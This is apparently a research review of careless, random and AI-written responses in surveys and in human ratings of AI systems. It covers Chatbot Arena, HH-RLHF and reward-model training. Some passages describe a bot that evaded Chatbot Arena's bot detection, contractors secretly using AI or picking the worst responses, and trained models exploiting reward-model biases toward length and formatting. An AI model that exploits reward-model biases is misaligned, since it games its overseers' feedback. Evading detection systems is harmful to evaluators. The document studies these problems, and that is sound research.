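The hypomania, depression and anxiety questionnaires each have seven questions scored from 0 to 3, so random clicking would produce an average total of 10.5. The careless group averaged close to that on all three. But its members also favored the right-hand side of the page, which on these three questionnaires meant more severe symptoms, so their clicking wasn't purely random.

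In the full sample, scores on these three questionnaires correlated with almost every measure of how people played the game. These included general measures, such as accuracy, and measures of theoretical interest, such as whether a person learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones. A researcher could have concluded from these correlations that depression changes learning. After Zorowitz and colleagues removed the 85 careless people, the correlations with depression disappeared, and so did many of the others.

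Removing 85 people makes any correlation harder to detect, so the researchers checked whether the smaller sample explained the change. They repeatedly removed the same number of people at random, and the pattern of correlations stayed much closer to the original than when they removed those 85. When they built samples of different sizes with the same share of careless respondents, false positives became more common as the samples grew, except when that share was very low.

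Only 26 people had played the game at chance level, and dropping them, the most common precaution in this field, made little difference. Zorowitz and colleagues also compared the tenth of participants who looked most suspicious in the game with the tenth who looked most suspicious on the questionnaires, and only about two people in five were in both groups. Of 49 recent online studies they reviewed, 80% had screened participants on the task and 39% on the questionnaires.

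One objection to screening out careless participants is that depressed people might really be less attentive, so screening would remove the patients the study is about. Zorowitz and colleagues examined this in 35 patients with a confirmed diagnosis of depression and 17 healthy volunteers, some of whom took part more than once. The patients failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%) and the volunteers in 6 of 20 (30%). These numbers are too small to settle the matter, but they show no sign that depression caused the failures.

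A second study, with 393 people, a harder game and different questionnaires, largely repeated the result. Both platforms had tightened their quality controls by then, and 14% of participants failed a bogus item. False correlations appeared again, but this time screening on the game alone removed them. The general effect therefore looks solid, but the best way to remove it seems to vary between studies.

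The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. *Careless Responding*, a 2024 paper in Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science, reanalyzed the data from three high-profile articles with rigorous participant screening. If the careless participants had been included, many of the published effects would have been larger, sometimes dramatically. The paper also reviewed studies with paid online samples in two prominent journals and found that most had done little or no screening. Some of their findings are probably too large or false, but identifying which ones would require reanalyzing the data.

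### When carelessness hides a relationship

Careless answers do sometimes weaken correlations, as the older view holds. If careless people click at random and their average answers happen to match everyone else's, they only weaken any existing correlation. For example, if they make up 10% of the sample and their answers are as spread out as everyone else's, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.45.

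Ertuna and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. The correlation between students' awareness of sustainable development and their sense of social responsibility rose from 0.351 to 0.376 after the researchers removed the 126 careless students. The correlation between awareness and a sense of duty to volunteer rose from 0.288 to 0.321. Neither change was statistically significant. When the researchers also counted long runs of identical answers and inconsistent answers as careless, the first correlation didn't rise.

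The wording of the statements helps explain why the effect was so small. Someone who agrees with everything gets a high score on a scale where agreeing with any statement raises the score. If agreeing with some statements lowers it instead, that person scores closer to the middle. They then contribute little to a correlation between two scales, although their answers to individual statements are still distorted.

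Careless people's answers to different questions can also covary, which the formula includes as Cov(careless). Kam (2019), in *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, distinguishes two kinds of careless respondents. Those who click at random lower the correlations between statements, while those who give identical answers raise them, as in Kay's Mechanical Turk data.

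Both kinds of carelessness can blur the difference between distinct traits. Kam gave 436 students in Shanghai, recruited as pairs of roommates, a questionnaire measuring six personality traits, including honesty. Each student also rated their roommate. When Kam analyzed everyone's answers, honesty did not appear as a separate trait in either set of ratings, and several statements about extraversion were grouped under a trait that Kam couldn't identify. Only 59 of the 436 students had failed more than the permitted number of attention checks.

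Carelessness can also do the reverse and make one trait look like two. Nieto and colleagues cite simulations in which 10% of respondents ignored negative wording. That was enough for the analysis to find a second trait made up only of the negatively worded statements.

So a researcher can't assume that carelessness makes a result conservative. Whether it inflates or weakens a correlation depends on how attentive people score on each measure, how careless people answer, and how the statements are worded. A researcher can often know the wording and the attentive people's likely scores in advance. It is harder to predict how careless people will answer, and a sample usually contains several kinds of careless people.

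### Why rare answers suffer most

A survey doesn't need two measures to go wrong. Suppose 1% of people have done something unusual, and 10% of respondents answer yes or no at random. The survey will report

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%

Suppose 1% of people do something, and a survey of 1,000 people includes 100 careless ones who answer yes or no at random. Nine attentive people say yes truthfully and about 50 careless people say yes by chance, so the reported rate is 5.9% and about 85% of the yes answers are false. If the careless people always say yes, the reported rate rises to 10.9%. For something that 60% of people do, random answers from the same 100 people would change the result by only one point, to 59%.

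Even good screening can leave a large error. If a check catches 80 of the 100 careless people and flags no attentive ones, the remaining 20 still give ten false yes answers, compared with nine true ones. The survey's estimate is then about 2.1%, still about double the true rate.

Random clicking also makes unrelated rare things look connected. Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect 1% of people. If 10% of respondents choose yes or no with equal probability for each illness, the survey will show a correlation of about 0.39 between the two. Something similar may have happened in the survey behind *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having "Syndomitis" or "Chekalism"*, in which 25% of 6,832 Mechanical Turk workers reported an illness that doesn't exist. All of them had good approval records. Those who reported a fake illness also reported more real ones and worse general health.

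### The people who drank bleach

The best-known misleading estimate of a rare behavior comes from a May 2020 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which asked Americans how they were protecting themselves from COVID-19. Four percent said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. Separate questions found 4% for soapy water and 4% for household cleaner. If these answers were true, millions of people were poisoning themselves.

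In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey twice that summer, with 600 and then 688 people, using the same questions and sample provider. They again got 4% for each of the three practices. They also added attention tests and some questions to which nobody should say yes. In the first sample, 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and 12.2% said they could name from memory every senator who had ever served.

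In the first sample, 37.9% of people who failed any of the tests claimed to have drunk or gargled at least one of the three liquids, compared with 1.3% of those who passed. In the second sample, the researchers also asked people to confirm their answers. Twelve people who passed the initial tests reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product, but only three confirmed this. Two of the three said it had been an accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old with four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

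Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents made all of the reports. That 100% figure is partly a matter of definition, because in the second sample they counted anyone who failed to confirm the answer as problematic. Several of them also work for CloudResearch, which sells screening tools. Still, the answers to the follow-up questions are persuasive. No one in the second sample gave a believable account of drinking a cleaning product to avoid the virus, while people who had sprayed their clothes with alcohol described it in detail.

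Some errors came from people who were paying some attention. One respondent who reported drinking soapy water explained that their mother had once washed their mouth out for swearing. When the true rate is close to zero, occasional misreadings can produce most of the yes answers.

Problematic respondents also overreported the dangerous cleaning practices and underreported ordinary extra housecleaning, which most other people had done. In the second sample, the dangerous practices explained about 15% of the variation in reported health problems among problematic respondents and essentially none among the rest. Without screening, the survey would have seemed to show that people were drinking bleach and that such practices were making them ill.

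### False groups and the winning side

Pew's surveys contain many more such claims. In the 2024 survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. About 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things.

Differences between groups are even less reliable than overall rates. Suppose a survey asks whether people have done something that 1% of men and 1% of women have done. If 12% of men and 4% of women answer at random, the survey will report 6.9% for men and 3.0% for women, a difference that doesn't exist. Some respondents also misstate which group they belong to. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer suspects that people who answer falsely often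 claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because claiming to belong to groups that researchers want gets them into more surveys. Another explanation for the false claims of Hispanic ethnicity is that surveys often ask about it in a yes-or-no question.

Bogus respondents barely change the results of many ordinary questions. In the 2020 study, Kennedy and colleagues found little or no effect on party affiliation or on views about gun laws. Removing bogus respondents lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points in the opt-in panels and by four, from 37% to 33%, on a crowdsourcing platform. A shift of that size hardly matters in one poll, but it goes the same way every time, so averaging a hundred such polls doesn't remove it.

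A researcher who knows that careless answers are biased may still not know in which direction. In Pew's 2024 survey, people who wrote irrelevant or nonsensical answers said they had voted for Trump over Kamala Harris by a margin of 29 points, and those who said yes to almost everything did so by 30. The candidates were listed in random order, so these people weren't just clicking the first name. But in an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, those who said yes to almost everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many of them name whoever won.

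In 2024 this habit happened to make the poll look more accurate. The unscreened sample had Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the real result, in which Trump got about 50%. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris three points ahead, and CloudResearch's screening put her six ahead. Too many of the attentive respondents were Harris voters, and the careless respondents' answers had offset that excess.

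## Careless and AI-written judgments in ratings of AI systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys, where researchers choose the questions and can hide checks among them. Ratings of AI systems are harder to examine because developers publish few of them, and in most public datasets each person judges an item only once, so nobody can tell whether that person would give the same answer again.

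### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues found two public datasets in which the same people had judged identical or similar material more than once. In PRISM, people chatted with AI models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people read requests to a chatbot and scored the harmfulness of each from 0 to 100. Developers use the first kind of judgment to make models more helpful and the second to make them safer.

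The researchers used software to find similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

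Neither percentage is a rate of carelessness, and both include differences that a careful rater might well make. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers themselves expected people to score the two requests differently. In one pair, the first request asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Anyone who scored the second request 20 points higher added to the 35.7%, although the researchers' later analysis classes that answer as consistent. Their tables imply that 106 of the 240 gaps were of this kind. Without them, the rate falls to at most 20%. (The paper's main text and its appendix define "consistent" differently for these four pairs, but only the appendix's definition fits the published counts.)

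The other three pairs are a cleaner test because the researchers judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for the reactor requests.

The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses, and the same model wrote both responses in only 44. An appendix also reports a much higher rate of 54.9%, from 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Those pairs seem to be matched by prompt alone, so they would include different responses to the same message, which a careful rater should often score differently. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs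 probably rests on this larger set too.

### Is inattention the cause?

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference, and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed only four cases to confusion or inattention. In one of these, the model had repeated the user's message, and the same person scored that response at 1 and at 47. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

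By this count, inattention explains at most 9% of the contradictions. But the researchers inferred the causes mainly from what people were rating. When someone gave erratic scores to a greeting, they concluded that the person had no preference about greetings, though someone who clicked without reading would have left the same scores. If all 25 contradictions classed as non-attitudes were careless clicks, the share due to inattention would be 66%.

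The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify some cases differently. They take some reassurance from having classified all 18 contradictions about generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This is weak support, because the type of content was one of their criteria for classifying cases. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate any rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

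Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the contradictions, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They give no figures for this, and passing a check shows only that a rater was reading at that moment.

The PluriHarms results offer better evidence for the same conclusion. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale will score two requests more than 30 points apart about 49% of the time. On the Goldman Sachs questions, 5% of people had a gap that large, which suggests that at most about 10% were clicking at random, though with only 100 people the true share could be around twice that. Nearly the same people rated the app and reactor requests. If 10% of them clicked at random, that would produce large gaps in only about 5% of cases. The actual rates were 22% and 24%, so most of those gaps probably have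 another cause.

This calculation covers only people who click at random throughout. Other raters may have skimmed, recognizing a harmless question about a bank but then scoring a long technical request hastily. Others may have left the slider in one place, which would make them look perfectly consistent.

The average scores suggest that the cause differs between the two pairs. The first version of the reactor request averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7. People who weren't reading would have given both versions about the same average, so many raters must have noticed the wording. Their reaction wasn't necessarily a mistake, because one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a careful reader could find the first version more worrying since it mentions ignoring alarms. The two app questions averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so the large individual differences nearly canceled out. Random clicking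 would produce this pattern, but so would attentive people who couldn't decide whether the question was harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, with only 15 participants. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to requests that differed only in wording.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to rate content as less harmful. When they divided the raters into two halves by consistency, the less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Across all raters, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. If unreliable raters are also lenient, a model trained on their ratings may learn to treat harmful requests as acceptable.

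But this result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or matching requests. The researchers had three AI models sort the requests into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's scores

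A ratio near 0 means the person scored everything in the theme alike. A ratio near 1 means their scores varied as much within the theme as across randomly chosen requests. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences, but a person who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will also get one.

The limits of the scale could then make strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones. Dividing the variance within a theme by the variance in random sets removes this advantage for someone who scores everything near 100, because both variances are small. The problem remains when a person gives high scores to some themes and low scores to others.

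Suppose half the requests are harmless questions about money, a quarter are about moderate violence and a quarter are about severe violence. A strict rater gives 0 to the money questions, 90 to moderate violence and 100 to severe violence. A lenient rater gives 0, 10 and 80. Each rater would give exactly the same scores as before if asked again.

For the violence theme, the strict rater's variance is 25, compared with about 2,269 for random sets, a ratio of 0.01. The lenient rater's variance is 1,225, compared with about 1,119 for random sets, a ratio of 1.1. By this measure, the lenient rater looks completely unstable, and the strict rater looks almost perfectly consistent because the top of the scale leaves little room between moderate and severe.

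An effect like this could produce a strong negative correlation even if every rater were perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report whether people with high ratios also contradicted themselves on the matching requests, which would help show how much of the correlation is real. In their model, the ratio seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater. The variance between themes was 0.036, compared with 0.008 between people, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost nothing.

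Careless clicking could also contribute to the correlation. Someone who clicked at random would have a ratio of about 1 and an average score of about 50, which would look lenient if attentive people averaged more than 50. But the 14 requests in the seven pairs averaged only about 55 across all raters. If those requests are typical of the dataset, random clicking lowers a person's average too little to explain most of the 13-point difference.

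### The 18.6% of reversed verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above the middle of the scale as "harmful". They did this with all the raters, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half.

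According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of raters reversed 17 of the verdicts reached with all raters, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to combine these counts, since their sum, 28, is almost exactly 18.6% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. If so, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed about 11% of verdicts (17 of 150).

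Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, because when opinion on a request is evenly divided, the majority among five people often depends on which five were drawn. Zorowitz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their psychiatry study by also removing the same number of people at random, for comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues report no such comparison, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 reversals had anything to do with consistency. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

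### The claim that 39% of HH-RLHF is noise

Another way to look for bad ratings is to train a model on them and see which ones conflict with its predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five public datasets, including HH-RLHF, a large collection of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 for training helpful and harmless models.

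Cleanlab, an open-source tool, compares each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that example. It flags the labels that the predictions most clearly contradict. In HH-RLHF, it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
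| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy. Their method scores one response at a time, so the 39% is a share of individual responses, not the share of comparisons in which raters chose the wrong response. Each comparison therefore seems to have become two samples, with the winning response labeled good and the losing one labeled bad.

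This conversion can create apparent errors where the rater made none. Suppose a rater reads two excellent answers and correctly picks the slightly better one. The conversion then labels the other answer bad, and a model that can recognize a good answer will contradict that label. If every comparison were between two good answers or two bad ones, half the labels would look wrong even if every rater had chosen perfectly.

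The conversion may also explain why two datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, have much higher rates than the others. Both consist of comparisons, which SHP takes from Reddit votes rather than from paid raters. For the other three datasets, Pan and colleagues used scores that people or AI models gave each response separately.

Even with real comparisons, a disagreement between a rater and a model doesn't prove that the rater was wrong. The model may be wrong, or the rater may hold a minority view. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so no human inattention was involved, yet Cleanlab flagged a larger share of them than of the human labels in HelpSteer.

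The method can also miss careless votes. If many raters choose the longer response without reading, a model trained on their choices will learn to predict that longer responses win. Its predictions will then match the careless votes and conflict with the votes of people who read both responses and preferred the shorter one. The true share of careless ratings in HH-RLHF could therefore be above or below 39%.

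### Random votes on public leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena got free access to AI models and could vote for the better of two responses. They weren't paid, so they had no financial reason to rush, but they also had little reason to read carefully. The site's rankings matter because developers advertise them, and researchers check automated tests against them.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of careless visitors. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models, assumed that all were sincere, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the rankings of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st place.

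Zhao and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and say they cannot estimate the real share. The changes in rank also look more like chance than a consistent effect. With 5% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places, but with 10% it rose five. Random votes shrink the gaps between all the models' scores, so chance can more easily reorder models with similar scores. Together, the three models also appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so their scores were already less certain. The average changes over many simulations would probably be much smaller.

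Votes that all favor the same model have a more predictable effect. When Zhao and colleagues used 10% of the votes to favor one of the three models, that model always rose in the rankings. Llama-2-7b-chat went from 21st to 17th, Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th, and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th.

A program can also cast votes like these. On 13 October 2024, the researchers had one enter 100 prompts on the live site and submit votes, and it got past two bot-detection services. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the rankings.

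Careless votes would be difficult to remove by looking for disagreement, because careful raters can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the job well, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement was weak at best. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across different pairs of models and aspects of quality.

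### Two votes that changed first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it changed. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped the models in first and second place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

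Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The two they removed were both surprising defeats, in which a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such votes count so heavily because of how the Bradley-Terry formula weights results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its score with a weight of only 0.05, while a loss lowers it with a weight of 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins. A visitor who clicks at random picks the weaker model half the time, so careless votes do the most damage when the two models are very unequal. Nobody knows whether the two influential votes were careless, since an attentive person may have preferred the weaker model's answer.

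A few results can decide a ranking whenever the leaders are close, so this kind of fragility isn't by itself a sign of careless voting. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on 109,892 NBA basketball games and found that removing 17 of them, or 0.015%, changed the top team.

The most robust ranking they tested came from MT-bench, which used 80 carefully designed questions, answers from only six models, and votes from experts. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change which model came first. They suggest that the expert raters and better questions made the ranking more robust. The experts can't be the whole reason, though, because a version of MT-bench judged by an AI model was also far more robust than Chatbot Arena. Changing first place in that version required removing 1.7% of the votes.

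### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Most of what outsiders know about carelessness in AI companies' private rating work comes from leaks and interviews. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a report by Inc. magazine, which obtained leaked internal documents about Bulba Experts, a program Scale AI ran for Google.

The program was supposed to hire specialists to help train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam" from March 2023 to April 2024. The documents define spam as gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot, so the term covers several problems besides carelessness.

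Former workers told Inc. that Scale didn't check whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. Many spammers got paid, and some the company had caught disguised their location and came back. A former manager said that another team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Scale also advised supervisors to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text.

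Scale said that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. In that response, Scale didn't deny that contributors submitted spam. The disagreement is about how much of it reached customers, and the documents Landymore described don't show that. A former manager claimed that there weren't enough people to track down the spammers, which makes it hard to believe that Scale caught everything.

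### Contractors dismissed for using AI

A more recent case involves people who rate ChatGPT's responses. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than 10,000 people. On one of these projects, contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, rate and critique its responses, and check for problems such as excessive flattery.

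Contractors are not allowed to use AI for this work. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for it, and one claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI to complete a task.

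This is much stricter than Prolific, where researchers paid for nearly all AI-assisted submissions. But enforcement depends on reviewers noticing AI use. One document tells them to judge the overall pattern of a person's work rather than use AI detectors, which are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written critiques, and a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and then clicks on it leaves no writing for reviewers to check.

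Neither case gives a prevalence rate. The Scale documents, as reported, don't give the share of submissions that were spam, and "tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%. The number of dismissals also depends on how hard reviewers look and how often they are wrong. Some dismissed contractors may write like a chatbot without using one, while other contractors may use AI for months without anyone noticing.

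A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same material. That may be true of the random choices, but every vote for a response they knew was the worst pushes the model in the wrong direction.

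## What careless ratings do to a reward model

In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 20% of whom didn't read the responses, the response that 60% of careful raters preferred got 58% of the votes when the careless raters chose at random, but only 48% when they all chose the other response because it was longer. The larger the majority of careful raters who prefer a response, the more careless raters it takes to reverse the result.

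### Coin flips and longer responses

Suppose a share P of careful readers prefer response A to response B, and a share e of all raters flip coins instead of reading. Half of the coin flips land on A, so A's share of the votes is

(1 − e)P + e/2

A's lead over an even split is then (1 − e)(P − 1/2), which is the careful readers' lead multiplied by 1 − e. The lead shrinks as more people flip coins, but it disappears only if everyone does. If 90% of raters flip coins, a response that 60% of careful readers prefer still gets 51% of the votes.

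The smaller lead makes ratings more expensive, because a buyer needs about 1.6 times as many votes to tell 58% from an even split as reliably as 60%.

Now suppose the careless raters always pick the longer response, and A is the shorter one. None of them vote for A, so its share is

(1 − e)P

To win, A needs (1 − e)P to be more than one half, which means

P > 1 / (2(1 − e))

When 20% of raters always pick the longer response, the shorter one wins a majority only if more than 62.5% of the other raters prefer it.

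| Share of raters who always pick the longer response | Share of careful readers who must prefer the shorter one for it to win |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 50.5% |
| 5% | More than 52.6% |
| 10% | More than 55.6% |
| 20% | More than 62.5% |
| 30% | More than 71.4% |
| 40% | More than 83.3% |
| 50% | It can't win |

More votes only make the wrong result more likely. In the 48% case, the longer response wins outright about 62% of the time with 100 votes, 89% of the time with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000.

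A real group of raters probably includes several kinds of careless people. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of these formulas in which each source of bias has its own share of the data and its own preferences. For example, if 10% of raters choose at random and another 10% choose by length, the threshold is 56.25%.

If the side each response appears on is randomized, a rater who always clicks the left-hand one does no more harm than one who flips a coin. Randomization can't do the same for a rater who always picks the longer response, because length is part of the response itself.

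### One vote per pair

In most datasets each pair of responses gets a single vote, so a reward model can't learn much from any one pair and has to find features that predict votes across thousands of pairs. Random votes don't favor any feature, so their effects tend to cancel out, but votes cast for the longer response all favor length, so their effects add up.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 response pairs, length is unrelated to quality. Careful raters prefer the shorter response by 60% to 40% in half of the pairs, and the longer one by the same margin in the other half. If 20% of raters always pick the longer response instead, it gets 52% of the votes in the first half and 68% in the second, or 60% overall. A reward model trained on these votes is likely to learn to add points for length.

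A reward model can learn to favor longer responses even if few raters choose by length. If 1% of raters always pick the longer response and the rest are evenly split, the longer response wins 50.5% of the time. With 100,000 votes, that is about three standard errors from an even split.

Testing the reward model on votes left out of its training may not expose the problem, because the same kinds of raters cast those votes. In the example with 20% length-followers, a perfect model of the careful readers would agree with 48% of the votes in the first half and 68% in the second, an average of 58%. A model that always picked the longer response would agree with 60%, so a developer who compared the two on these votes would choose the worse model.

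Real votes lean toward longer responses. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *From Lists to Emojis*). This isn't evidence of carelessness by itself, because a longer answer may well be more complete, and careful readers who value detail leave the same pattern in the data as careless raters who like the look of a long answer.

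Raters who ask a chatbot to choose for them may introduce other biases. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that were identical except for their formatting. With ties counted as half a win, it preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the version with links in 87.25% and the version with emojis in 86.75%. An unbiased judge would prefer each about 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may have different biases.

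### An early model that assumed 10% random votes

Developers have allowed for coin flips since the early days of learning from human comparisons. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that showed better behavior. The researchers fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assumed a 10% chance that the person had responded at random:

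P(vote for A) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability for A) + 0.05

Their reason was that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, which doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that chance does approach zero as the score gap grows. At a gap of 10, the formula predicts a vote for the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one misclick pushes the gap down with almost the maximum force of 1.

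With the adjustment, the same vote has a probability of about 5%, and its force drops to about 0.0008. When the gap is only 1, people could reasonably vote for the lower-scoring clip, so the force of that vote falls much less, from 0.73 to 0.61. The adjustment therefore mostly protects large gaps from occasional mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues did not measure the 10%. They say this adjustment and several others helped in early experiments, but they didn't test this one when they later removed parts of their method to see which mattered.

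Adjusting for random votes also can't correct for raters who pick the longer response. In the example where the shorter response gets 48% of the votes, removing an assumed 10% of random votes gives (0.48 − 0.05)/0.9, or 47.8%. That is slightly further than the raw figure from the 60% it gets from careful readers.

The researchers also compared the contractors' votes with error-free votes generated from the games' real scores. On most Atari games, the contractors' 5,500 votes worked about as well as the same number of error-free votes or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer error-free votes. Mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or their uneven pace of work might explain the loss. In the driving game Enduro, training on contractors' votes did better than a standard method that used the real score, because the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing another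 car, a consistent bias that happened to help.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A model in training can raise its score by producing more of whatever the reward model favors, though the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. With a penalty of strength β, the model that best balances score against penalty gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

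The table shows what happens if 60% of careful readers prefer a short answer to a long one, the starting model writes the two equally often, and β is 0.1, a value Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training.

| Raters | Votes for the short answer | Score advantage of the short answer | How often the trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 20% flip coins | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
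| 20% pick the longer answer | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

Raters who choose at random barely change the result, but the same number of raters who pick the longer answer turn a model that almost always writes the short answer into one that usually writes the long one. The effect could be smaller in practice, because actual training stops short of this theoretical optimum. It could also be larger, because a real model can choose from far more than two answers, including some much longer than any that raters compared.

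Zhang and colleagues tested the whole process with formatting instead of length. They removed every example that contained bold text or lists from a set of comparisons labeled by GPT-4. They then added a small number of pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of this kind for each type of formatting.

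| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs at most, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. The experiment was a worst case in some ways. The researchers had removed all other examples of the formatting, so no careful votes contradicted the added ones. The two responses in each added pair also had the same content, so only the formatting could explain the vote. A reward model would find it harder to learn from careless votes on ordinary pairs. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't dismiss biased votes just because they make up less than 1% of the data.

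The researchers then used four of their reward models to train a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. The trained models all used more bold text and lists than the original, even the one whose reward model was trained without biased pairs. Bias grew most when the model kept writing new responses for the reward model to score. In one such run, a first round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single batch of 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can change its formatting more easily than improve its content.

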